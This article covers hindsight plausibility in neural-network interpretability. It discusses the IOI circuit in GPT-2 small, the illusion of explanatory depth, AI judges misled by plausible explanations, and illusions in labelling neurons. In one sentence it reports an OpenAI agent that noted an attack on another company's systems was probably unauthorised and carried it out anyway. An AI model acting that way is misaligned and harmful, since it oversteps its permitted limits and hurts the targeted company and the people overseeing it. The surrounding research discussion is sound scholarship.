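# Hindsight Plausibility in Explanations of Neural Network Circuits

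## What a circuit explanation claims

Hindsight plausibility is the extra persuasiveness an explanation gains from being written to fit results already known. It is a particular concern in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. A neural network does a large amount of arithmetic using settings that come from training on data, not from a programmer, so nobody starts out with a description of how it works. Researchers observe its behavior, look inside for the parts responsible, and then write an account of what those parts do, which may fit the results without being correct.

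Philosophers of science call an explanation mechanistic when it names parts and activities and shows how their organisation produces a phenomenon. Interpretability research aims at explanations of this kind, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues. In a language model, the parts are usually components of a transformer, the network design behind most current systems.

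### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers, and each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each of these components takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. The numbers a component outputs on a given input are called its activations.

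An MLP works on one position at a time. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each one before it, and the weights sum to one. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head collects information from all these positions in proportion to their weights, transforms it and adds it to the stream at the current position. Both the weights and the collected information depend on what is in the stream, so an early head can change where a later head attends and what it collects.

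The final state of the stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. This lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from single components, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. After a rescaling step, the model turns the final sum into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The components' outputs are not independent, because removing an early head changes the input to later heads and may change their outputs.

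A circuit is a subset of these components and the connections between them that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe two lines of work. In the first, researchers look for a minimal set of attention heads and MLPs that reproduces a behaviour across a whole dataset. In the second, they trace how the model reached its answer on a single prompt, using circuits made of features, which are directions or units in the activations that seem to stand for concepts.

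### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example of a circuit made of attention heads, found in GPT-2 small. Although GPT-2 small is now a very old model, researchers still test new methods on this circuit. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated interpretability system with published analyses, including the analysis of this circuit.

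Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". "John" is the subject of the last clause and "Mary" is its indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. A short procedure solves all of them: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

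The model's score was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Mary" gets a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 12. The difference is 3, and the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since probabilities grow exponentially with logits (e³ ≈ 20). If interfering with some head lowers "Mary" to 14 and raises "John" to 12.5, the difference falls to 1.5, so the model's preference for "Mary" has halved by this measure. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change the difference. Over 100,000 sentences, the actual average difference was 3.56, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time.

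The measure compares only the two names, so a third word can outscore both without affecting it. The average probability of the right name was only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small was 79.7 percent accurate in its own run of the task, so there are mistakes as well as correct predictions for a circuit to explain.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced the signal from one head, along a chosen route, with the signal the same head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference changed a lot, they counted the head as important. They first found the heads that write directly to the output, then the heads that influence those, and so on back. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. "S" in the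 table stands for the subject, here "John".

| Group | Heads | Role in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one, and so also signal a repeat |
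| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

Some of these claims are quite detailed. For instance, the S-inhibition heads pass on both which name was repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by giving these heads activations from altered sentences in which the position, the name, or both were reversed. The logit difference came close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where position and name are each +1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. Position therefore had more than twice the effect of name. With both signals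 reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" before.

### Three claims in one explanation

Anyone who offers this circuit as an explanation claims that these heads matter, that each does the job its label describes, and that nothing else in the model matters for the task. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the signals from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head within it), the logit difference fell sharply, and when they replaced those from 10.7 and 11.10, it rose. These interventions show that all five heads affect the answer directly, but they don't establish what any of the heads computes.

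The researchers found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, which suggested that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers then ran a test that could have shown this idea to be wrong. They passed names through each head's copying weights alone and counted how often the same name came out among the top five tokens. It did more than 95 percent of the time for these three heads, against less than 20 percent for an average head. The labels "duplicate token head" and "induction head" have weaker support, and the researchers list checks on them that they left out for lack of time.

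A head's label can also be only roughly accurate. Earlier researchers had described one head in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, a different small model, as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of general text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The label may be wrong even though the head may well matter for the task.

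The claim that nothing else matters is the hardest to support, and it holds for IOI only with qualifications. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads and left the MLPs running as normal. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together left the model unable to do the task, so "nothing else" means no other attention heads. Even this narrower claim is in some doubt. The circuit on its own keeps 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, but it fails the most demanding ablation tests, which replace components' activations to see whether the behaviour depends on them. The claim also covers only sentences like those in the 15 templates, since a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a set of examples, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. An explanation of the model's correct answers also doesn't account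 for its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) argues that a circuit which answers correctly where the model errs may leave out whatever decided the model's real choice.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The IOI account remains believable despite these gaps because it is orderly and its steps match how a person might solve the problem. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to the person judging it, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes the computation that produces the behaviour. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations can give a sensible reason for every decision a model makes without using any information from inside the model.

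Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when someone, such as a judge reading why a model predicted that a defendant will reoffend, acts on the supposed reasoning.

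They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will usually find one.

Circuit papers also use "faithfulness" in a narrower sense, for a score of how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, such as the 87 percent for IOI. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness and contrasts it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the steps inside the model. A table of memorised sums and a procedure that carries digits can give identical answers to every addition problem in a test, so matching outputs would not show which of the two was being used. Likewise, a high score for the IOI circuit supports the choice of heads far more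 than it supports their labels.

### Writing the story last

Hindsight plausibility gets its name from the order of work. The researcher sees the behaviour, inspects the parts, and then writes a story that joins them. Because the story only has to fit results that are already known, a capable writer can nearly always make it fit. The IOI study followed this order at each stage, tracing the important heads, looking at what they attend to, and then naming them. This is a legitimate way to form hypotheses, and a story written afterwards may be true, but it is a mistake to count the observations that suggested the story as evidence for it. The copying test on the name movers provided further evidence, but some other parts of the account had none when the study was published.

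Wang and colleagues offered guesses about two oddities in the circuit. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and the researchers speculated that this helps the model "hedge" and avoid a heavy penalty when it is wrong. They found the backup heads when they disabled all three name movers and the model still answered correctly. They suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Both guesses were sensible, and a reader in 2022 had little reason to think one more likely than the other.

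*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7, one of the two negative heads, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. When everything else in the head was removed, this mechanism preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect. The head does curb overconfidence, so the earlier guess of "hedging" was partly right, but it left out what triggers the head.

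The dropout hypothesis held up less well. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, and wrote that this disproved the hypothesis. Their result shows that dropout is not necessary for the effect, so it fails as a general explanation of why backup behaviour arises, but it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

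The opposite results would have been just as easy to explain, so the actual results don't support the explanation given for them. If the model had failed without the name movers, the explanation would have been that the task depends on these heads, as the account predicts. When it kept working, the explanation was that training had made it robust. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about a security incident in which an OpenAI agent noted that an attack on another company's systems was probably unauthorised and went ahead with it. One can say that success mattered more to the agent than the boundary did, but if it had stopped, one could have said that it understood the boundary and chose to respect it.

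Researchers have other names for overlapping problems. An "interpretability illusion" is a convincing but misleading result. *Position* (2026), which criticises the IOI paper for not stating the assumptions behind its causal claim, uses the term for experiments that change a model's behaviour by altering a direction in its activations that the behaviour may not normally depend on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "just-so story", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, for accounts that give only an illusion of understanding. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* applies it to explanations of a finished network that ignore how training produced it. A "dead salmon", from the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), is a plausible explanation that a method produces even when the network is random.

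## Why explanations feel right before they are tested

People tend to accept an explanation when it gives them a feeling of understanding, but that feeling is an unreliable guide to what they know. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability. Someone who understands a bicycle can predict what will happen if the chain comes off, answer questions about how it would behave with different parts, and perhaps repair it. The feeling of understanding is a sense of confidence that often accompanies this ability but can occur without it.

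The feeling is still useful because it helps people decide when to stop looking for more information. Nobody has time to learn everything about a bicycle, so a rough signal that they know enough is better than none. In research, the signal can come too early. Someone who already feels that a circuit makes sense has less reason to run the experiment that might prove the explanation wrong.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

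The best-known evidence is from 2002, when the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they know how everyday devices work until they try to explain them. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote out how the item works step by step, explaining how each step causes the next.

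Next, participants received a diagnostic question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) used the same procedure in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* and asked, for example, how pulling the handle of a hand pump makes air enter the chamber. Finally, participants read a short expert account of the device. They re-rated their original knowledge after writing their explanation, after the diagnostic question and after the expert account.

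Ylikoski reports that ratings fell at each stage and that participants often expressed shock at how little they knew. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman says in Cook's interview *You Do Not Think Alone* that people on average start by putting themselves at the middle of the scale, so their initial claims were not extravagant. Gaviria and Corredor give the size of the drop as d = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation, a figure that other researchers calculated from two of the 2002 studies. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating before explaining was higher than about 69 percent of the ratings afterwards.

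Rozenblit and Keil also tested facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) and stories (film plots), because general overconfidence would affect every kind of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, people overestimated their knowledge of facts and stories much less than their knowledge of mechanisms, and didn't overestimate their knowledge of procedures at all. Embarrassment doesn't explain the overestimate either, because ratings still fell, though by less, when Rozenblit and Keil warned participants that a test was coming, according to a passage from their paper quoted on the blog Skeptophilia. A circuit explanation describes a mechanism, which is the kind of knowledge people overrate most.

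### Why people overrate their grasp of mechanisms

Ylikoski describes several causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. People may confuse what they know with what they can see. The parts of a bicycle are visible, so someone looking at one can work out how they connect and then think they knew it all along. People may also confuse levels of description. Someone who learns what a car's brakes do feels a rush of insight and may assume they understand the brake lines and pads too.

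Explanations also have no obvious point at which they are complete. People can easily check whether they remember the capital of Peru, but it is much harder to check whether they have fully explained how a zipper works. Most people also rarely explain how anything works, so they have few past failures to learn from.

The confusion of levels is the closest match to circuit explanations. The account of the IOI circuit gives each group of attention heads a job, and a reader who knows the jobs may feel they also know how the heads do them. But saying that a name mover head attends to "Mary" and raises its logit doesn't explain how the head's weights produce this result.

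People can also mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. Someone asked how well they understand a ballpoint pen may be thinking only of what it does. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this idea by rewording the first rating. Of their 83 students, some rated their general understanding of each device and others rated their understanding of its "physical-mechanical" workings. The more specific wording shrank the illusion for a zipper and, by their account, eliminated it for a hand pump. The combined effect was d = 0.60, but that analysis treats two ratings from one student as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

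In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. The wording was the same for everyone, but one group saw pictures of whole devices and the other saw the same devices with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and 40 of the 41 devices got higher ratings when shown whole. In a second experiment, without pictures, students who had just answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than students who had answered questions about functions.

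These results do not fit well with the idea that visible parts create false confidence. Rozenblit and Keil based that idea on a correlation in which people gave higher ratings to devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. Zemla and Corral point out that such devices also tend to have fewer parts in total, so they may be easier to understand. If their own result carries over to neural networks, many unlabelled components should make a researcher less confident. False confidence would become a risk later, once the components have names and the account again reads like a description of functions.

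Part of the drop in ratings in the 2002 study, though probably not all of it, may therefore have come from people answering a slightly different question at the start. Rozenblit and Keil showed participants an example of a mechanistic explanation before the first rating, and they also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides, which have no function to confuse with a mechanism. For circuit explanations, this confusion is part of the problem, because a reader who mistakes a list of functions for a mechanism has overestimated what the explanation provides.

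How people explain something also affects how well they think they understand it. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013) reports that people became less sure of their understanding, and more moderate, when they explained in detail how a policy would work. Listing reasons for preferring the policy had neither effect. Listing the evidence for a circuit may be closer to listing reasons than to explaining how the circuit works, so a researcher who does this may not notice missing steps in the explanation.

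In 2023 Meyers and colleagues found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examined this in six preregistered experiments, with plans fixed in advance. Participants who explain how a zipper works, for example, become less sure that they understand how snow forms. Noticing a gap in one's knowledge of zippers can't directly reveal a gap in one's knowledge of snow, so some of the drop seems to be a general loss of confidence. The size of the drop therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much people had overrated their understanding of a particular device. The explanations themselves are better evidence, because a person who can't explain how a zipper works lacks that knowledge regardless of how they rate themselves.

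### Known outcomes and irrelevant detail

Hindsight bias is a different error, in which an event seems more likely once people know that it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Some were told that one of the outcomes had occurred. They judged that outcome to have been more likely than did readers who weren't told, and they also changed their minds about which facts in the description were important. Many later experiments have found the same bias.

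In interpretability, the known outcome is usually an experimental result. Once researchers know that GPT-2 small still answers correctly without its name mover heads, they are likely to feel they would have expected it. Facts that fit the result, such as the use of dropout in training, may also seem more important than before. To counter this, Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends writing down hypotheses before seeing the data.

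Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more attractive. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings, some good and some circular. Half of the explanations included a statement about the brain that added nothing to the logic. Non-experts and students on a neuroscience course found the circular explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, but neuroscientists did not. Hopkins and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2016 and found it in other sciences too. People preferred explanations that referred to a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding, even when the reference was irrelevant.

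Related work suggests that such details also change how much people think they understand. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment in which people rated their understanding of neuroscience higher when a text came with brain images than when it came with a bar graph of the same information. In another, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

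Explanations of neural networks are full of lower-level detail. "Head 9.9 copies the name" sounds more scientific than "the model copies the name", and it is more informative if an experiment has singled out that head. If many other heads would have given the same result, the number adds only an appearance of precision. The findings of Hopkins and colleagues give reason to expect this effect, though no experiment mentioned here tested it on explanations of neural networks.

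Too little detail can have a similar effect. *The Flatland Fallacy* (2018), a critique of theory in psychology, describes a "folk understanding bias", the feeling that a simple explanation has provided real understanding of something complex. It suggests this feeling is one reason psychologists settle for theories with too few dimensions. A circuit of seven groups of heads has the same appeal, whether or not the model's computation is that simple.

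### Whether scientists have the illusion too

Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the subject. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) notes recent views that scientists' explanations may also be coarse and full of gaps. Science still succeeds, which Keil attributes to scientists learning to draw on what other people understand.

Ylikoski suspects that the illusion is common in science but did not measure it in scientists, so the proposed reasons are hypotheses. Scientists rely on the same mental abilities as everyone else. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which authors often leave vague. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other specialties whose understanding they cannot judge, and they have no expert account to check their own against. Interpretability researchers lack such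 an account for almost every trained model. For example, they cannot look up how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object.

Gaviria and Corredor describe research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Graduates are not the same as working researchers, but the result suggests that expertise can make people more overconfident about the subject they studied.

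*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that most scientists believe they understand more than they do. It describes nine overlapping forms of this illusion. One is to understand something other than the thing that needs explaining. For example, a scientist may know the anatomy of the hippocampus, a brain region necessary for forming memories, and think that this explains how memories form. A researcher who has located the attention heads that a behaviour depends on could make the same mistake.

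Another is to think that a model which predicts well must also explain. One of their examples is a dice problem that Isaac Newton solved in the 1690s. The problem was to find whether a player is most likely to throw at least one six in six throws, at least two in twelve, or at least three in eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that the first is most likely. The probabilities are about 67, 62 and 60 percent. He also argued that a player who needs one six wins whenever a six appears, whereas a player who needs two can throw a six and still lose.

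Newton's reason sounds convincing and fits the answer he had calculated, but as Shiffrin and colleagues point out, it would give wrong answers to slight variants of the problem. If the dice are loaded so that a six comes up a quarter of the time, his reason applies just as well, yet the order reverses. The probabilities are now about 82, 84 and 86 percent, so getting at least three sixes in eighteen throws is the most likely.

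Their longest example is linear regression, fitting a straight line to data, which most scientists use and many misread. They also discuss a paradox in Canadian family sizes from the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). But they had fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95), because most French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families were smaller. Someone who saw only the national averages could easily think of a cultural reason why English speakers had larger families, even though they had smaller ones in both regions.

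Heck replies that this uses the word "illusion" too broadly. All explanations are incomplete, and many will turn out to be partly wrong, so incompleteness alone should not count as an illusion. Heck would reserve the word for scientists who ignore contrary evidence or don't realise how limited their explanations are. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Heck holds that researchers can never prove an explanation true but can often agree that one is almost certainly false. Researchers should therefore make precise predictions that could fail, and test a model in new conditions, since a good fit to existing data is necessary but not sufficient.

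The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Shiffrin and colleagues define the illusion as believing that one understands more than one does, which is close to Heck's narrower sense. They then call such illusions "inevitable" because the world is so complex. Heck's objection is strong here, because complexity guarantees that explanations are incomplete, but a scientist can know that an explanation is incomplete. For example, Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their account of the IOI circuit and said so, which is not an illusion in Heck's sense. A reader who thought the 26 heads were the model's whole computation would be under an illusion. Neither essay measures how many scientists make that kind of mistake.

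### Explanations written for a different case

If the mere presence of an explanation is part of what persuades people, an explanation with the wrong content should still raise their confidence. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with a placebo in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They trained a standard forecasting program to predict a French household's weekly electricity use and used a second method to divide each forecast into contributions from its inputs. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then turned these figures into written explanations.

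The same two models, both now old, also acted as judges in place of human readers. Each judge received a forecast, its inputs, the contributions and some statistics on the program's past accuracy. It estimated which of four size bands the forecast's error fell into and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. In some cases the judge also received the explanation for that forecast, and in others it received an explanation written for a different week.

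| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy, and the real ones did no better than the placebos. The small gaps in the table are well within the noise. Judges with the same information and no explanation were right 45.0 percent of the time in this experiment and 41.7 percent in another by the same researchers.

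Real explanations raised confidence (p = .002, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if they had no effect). The rise from placebo explanations was borderline (p = .051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the presence of text, not its content. The experiment suggests this but doesn't establish it, because the lack of a significant difference between real and placebo explanations (p = .12) doesn't show that they have the same effect. The changes were also small, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

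Lukassen and colleagues found a larger effect in another experiment. They altered the household's past consumption figures, making them too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, so that the program's forecasts became unreliable. Judges noticed the problem 30 percent of the time without an explanation, but only 15 percent of the time with one. The explanations accurately described how the program had used the false figures, so even an accurate explanation of a calculation can make people or models less likely to notice that the result is unreliable.

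### AI judges and plausible explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a stronger effect in a different task. They gave 14 AI models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans and charts. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. The models judged each answer on its own and with various supporting explanations. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the 14 judges, wrote the answers and explanations.

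The judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers when given no explanation, 29.7 percent when given a plain justification, and 28.6 percent when given step-by-step reasoning. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer 36 to 39 percent of the time. Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasive techniques, including threats, but these worked no better than ordinary explanation. On average, the judges rejected 29.9 percent of the wrong answers.

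The explanations also made judges less likely to reject right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. To find out what had changed, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and R is the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily.

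Without explanations, judges rejected an average of 42.4 percent of wrong answers and 23.3 percent of right ones (d′ = 0.54, c = −0.46). With plain justifications, they rejected 29.7 and 12.6 percent (d′ = 0.61, c = −0.84). Their ability to tell right from wrong (d′) hardly changed, but they became much readier to accept any answer (c). In the electricity experiment, explanations similarly made judges more likely to call both good and bad forecasts reliable.

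The results for mismatched explanations differ between the two studies. When Cai and colleagues attached reasoning from a different question, all 14 judges became more likely to reject the answer. Generic text also made them slightly more likely to reject it. In this task, an explanation had to support the particular answer to mislead. The results probably differ because the mismatch was easier to notice in this task. Reasoning about the wrong image often wouldn't fit the question at all, whereas two explanations of the same household's electricity use would mention the same inputs and differ mainly in their numbers. The studies also measured different things. Cai and colleagues asked judges whether they accepted a proposed answer, while judges in the other study reported how confident they were in their own guess.

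The effect was larger on average for the eight open models, which rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Two of the six commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw one, although explanations did mislead Luna on a separate set of questions. Warning the judges or having them solve the problem first gave only limited and inconsistent protection.

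Both studies used language models as judges. They are relevant because interpretability researchers now use language models to help produce and check explanations. If the model that checks an explanation is also biased toward plausible ones, it will tend to approve the same mistakes. Because the judges were models, the studies are not evidence about human psychology.

### Researchers who can experiment

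Nobody appears to have measured the illusion of explanatory depth in interpretability researchers. The claim that they are prone to it is an inference from studies of students, graduates and other groups.

One reason to doubt the inference is that interpretability researchers can experiment on what they are explaining, whereas people in the 2002 studies wrote down what they already knew about zippers. A researcher can switch off an attention head, run the model on thousands of sentences and see what changes. Ylikoski counts this kind of control as one sign of understanding. A researcher who keeps getting unexpected results should also become more cautious.

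An experiment can correct an explanation only if the explanation predicts a particular result. For example, when Wang and colleagues replaced the signals from the name mover heads, the logit difference fell. This result fits any account in which these heads favour the right name, whether or not they copy it. Practical experience can also leave gaps in people's understanding. Zemla and Corral cite a study in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame.

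Researchers also write their explanations down, which lowers people's ratings in the psychology experiments. How much this helps depends on what they write. Researchers who have to explain how an S-inhibition head changes where a name mover attends will soon find out whether they know, but they may not if they write only that the head "inhibits" the subject. Specialist knowledge probably also gives some protection, since the neuroscientists in the 2008 study were not misled by irrelevant statements about the brain.

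A direct test would be easy to design. Psychologists could ask researchers to rate their understanding of a well-known circuit, write a full explanation of one of its steps, predict the result of an unfamiliar intervention, and then rate their understanding again. The predictions would be more informative than the ratings, because explaining almost anything seems to lower people's ratings of how well they understand it.

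According to Shiffrin and colleagues, the mathematical models used to design aircraft wings work well, but even the scientists who develop them admit that they do not understand the models well enough to explain them. Some experts disagree and say that the equations of fluid dynamics provide the explanation. Manufacturers still test new wings in wind tunnels before building them into aircraft.

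## Labels written from examples already seen

Researchers can tell a convincing but false story about a single unit as easily as about a whole circuit. The unit may be a neuron (one of the numbers inside an MLP) or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. To find a unit's meaning, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model, pick out the passages on which the unit is most active, and look for something they share. If the top ten passages are all about songs, they label the unit "songs".

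If someone labels a unit "songs" after reading the ten passages that activate it most, the label is bound to fit those passages, but the unit may also be moderately active on thousands of others that have nothing to do with songs. In July 2024 the AI research group EleutherAI compared labels written from the top examples with labels written from examples across the whole range of activation. The labels from the top examples were too narrow and did worse overall.

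The choice of text also limits which patterns can appear. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. On average, 15 percent of the features in each layer's sparse autoencoder were never active, so the text contained no examples of what they respond to.

Top examples also leave out text that fits the label but doesn't activate the unit. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Someone who labels it "the word 'stop'" won't find the mistake by rereading the top passages, because they would never include a sentence about a bus stop.

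### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of text can matter. BERT is a Google language model from 2018. Its final layer summarises a sentence in 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

They first looked at neuron 221 using questions from the website Quora. The questions that activated it most included some about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. When they ran sentences from Wikipedia through the same model, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as a dogfight in the Battle of Britain. With sentences from novels, the top examples were about people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had good reason to be confident in the wrong label.

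To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons but only 14 percent of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Arbitrary directions, which mix many neurons at random, also produced patterns about as often as single neurons (82 percent). Finding a pattern was therefore not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

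The main cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers. The sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be close neighbours, so they usually share a topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost buildings might all be farms in one town and hotels in another, although neither has anything to do with being north. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of BERT's number space, so the cluster at the far end differs between collections. Some patterns may have been imaginary, since judges found them at different rates, with one finding 40 patterns in 25 sets and another finding 23 in 40 sets.

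Bolukbasi and colleagues left open the possibility that directions in BERT have general meaning. For some pairs of a neuron and a word, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, and this held in all four collections far more often than expected by chance. A list of top examples is a poor way to find such trends, because each sentence involves many concepts at once.

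They recommend testing labels on several datasets. A single dataset that mixes different kinds of text also helps, but *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which used one, concedes that the illusion could still occur. If a neuron reaches its highest activation only in one kind of text, all its top examples will be of that kind.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

A better test is to use the label to predict the neuron's activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short label. It then used the label to guess the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

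This method, called simulation scoring, can expose a bad label, but the result depends heavily on the passages used. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and weakly active on other verbs after those words, and GPT-4 labels it "the word 'stop'". The table shows invented activations for two six-word passages, with each word counted as one token.

| Passage | Real activations | Predicted from the label | Correlation |
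|---|---|---|---|
| we won't stop until it works | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| they stop here but don't stay | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.2 |

The label looks perfect on the top example but is misleading on the other passage. Across all twelve tokens, the correlation is 0.65, which still looks respectable. If the second passage had contained neither "stop" nor a verb after "don't", the combined correlation would have been 1.0, hiding the mistake.

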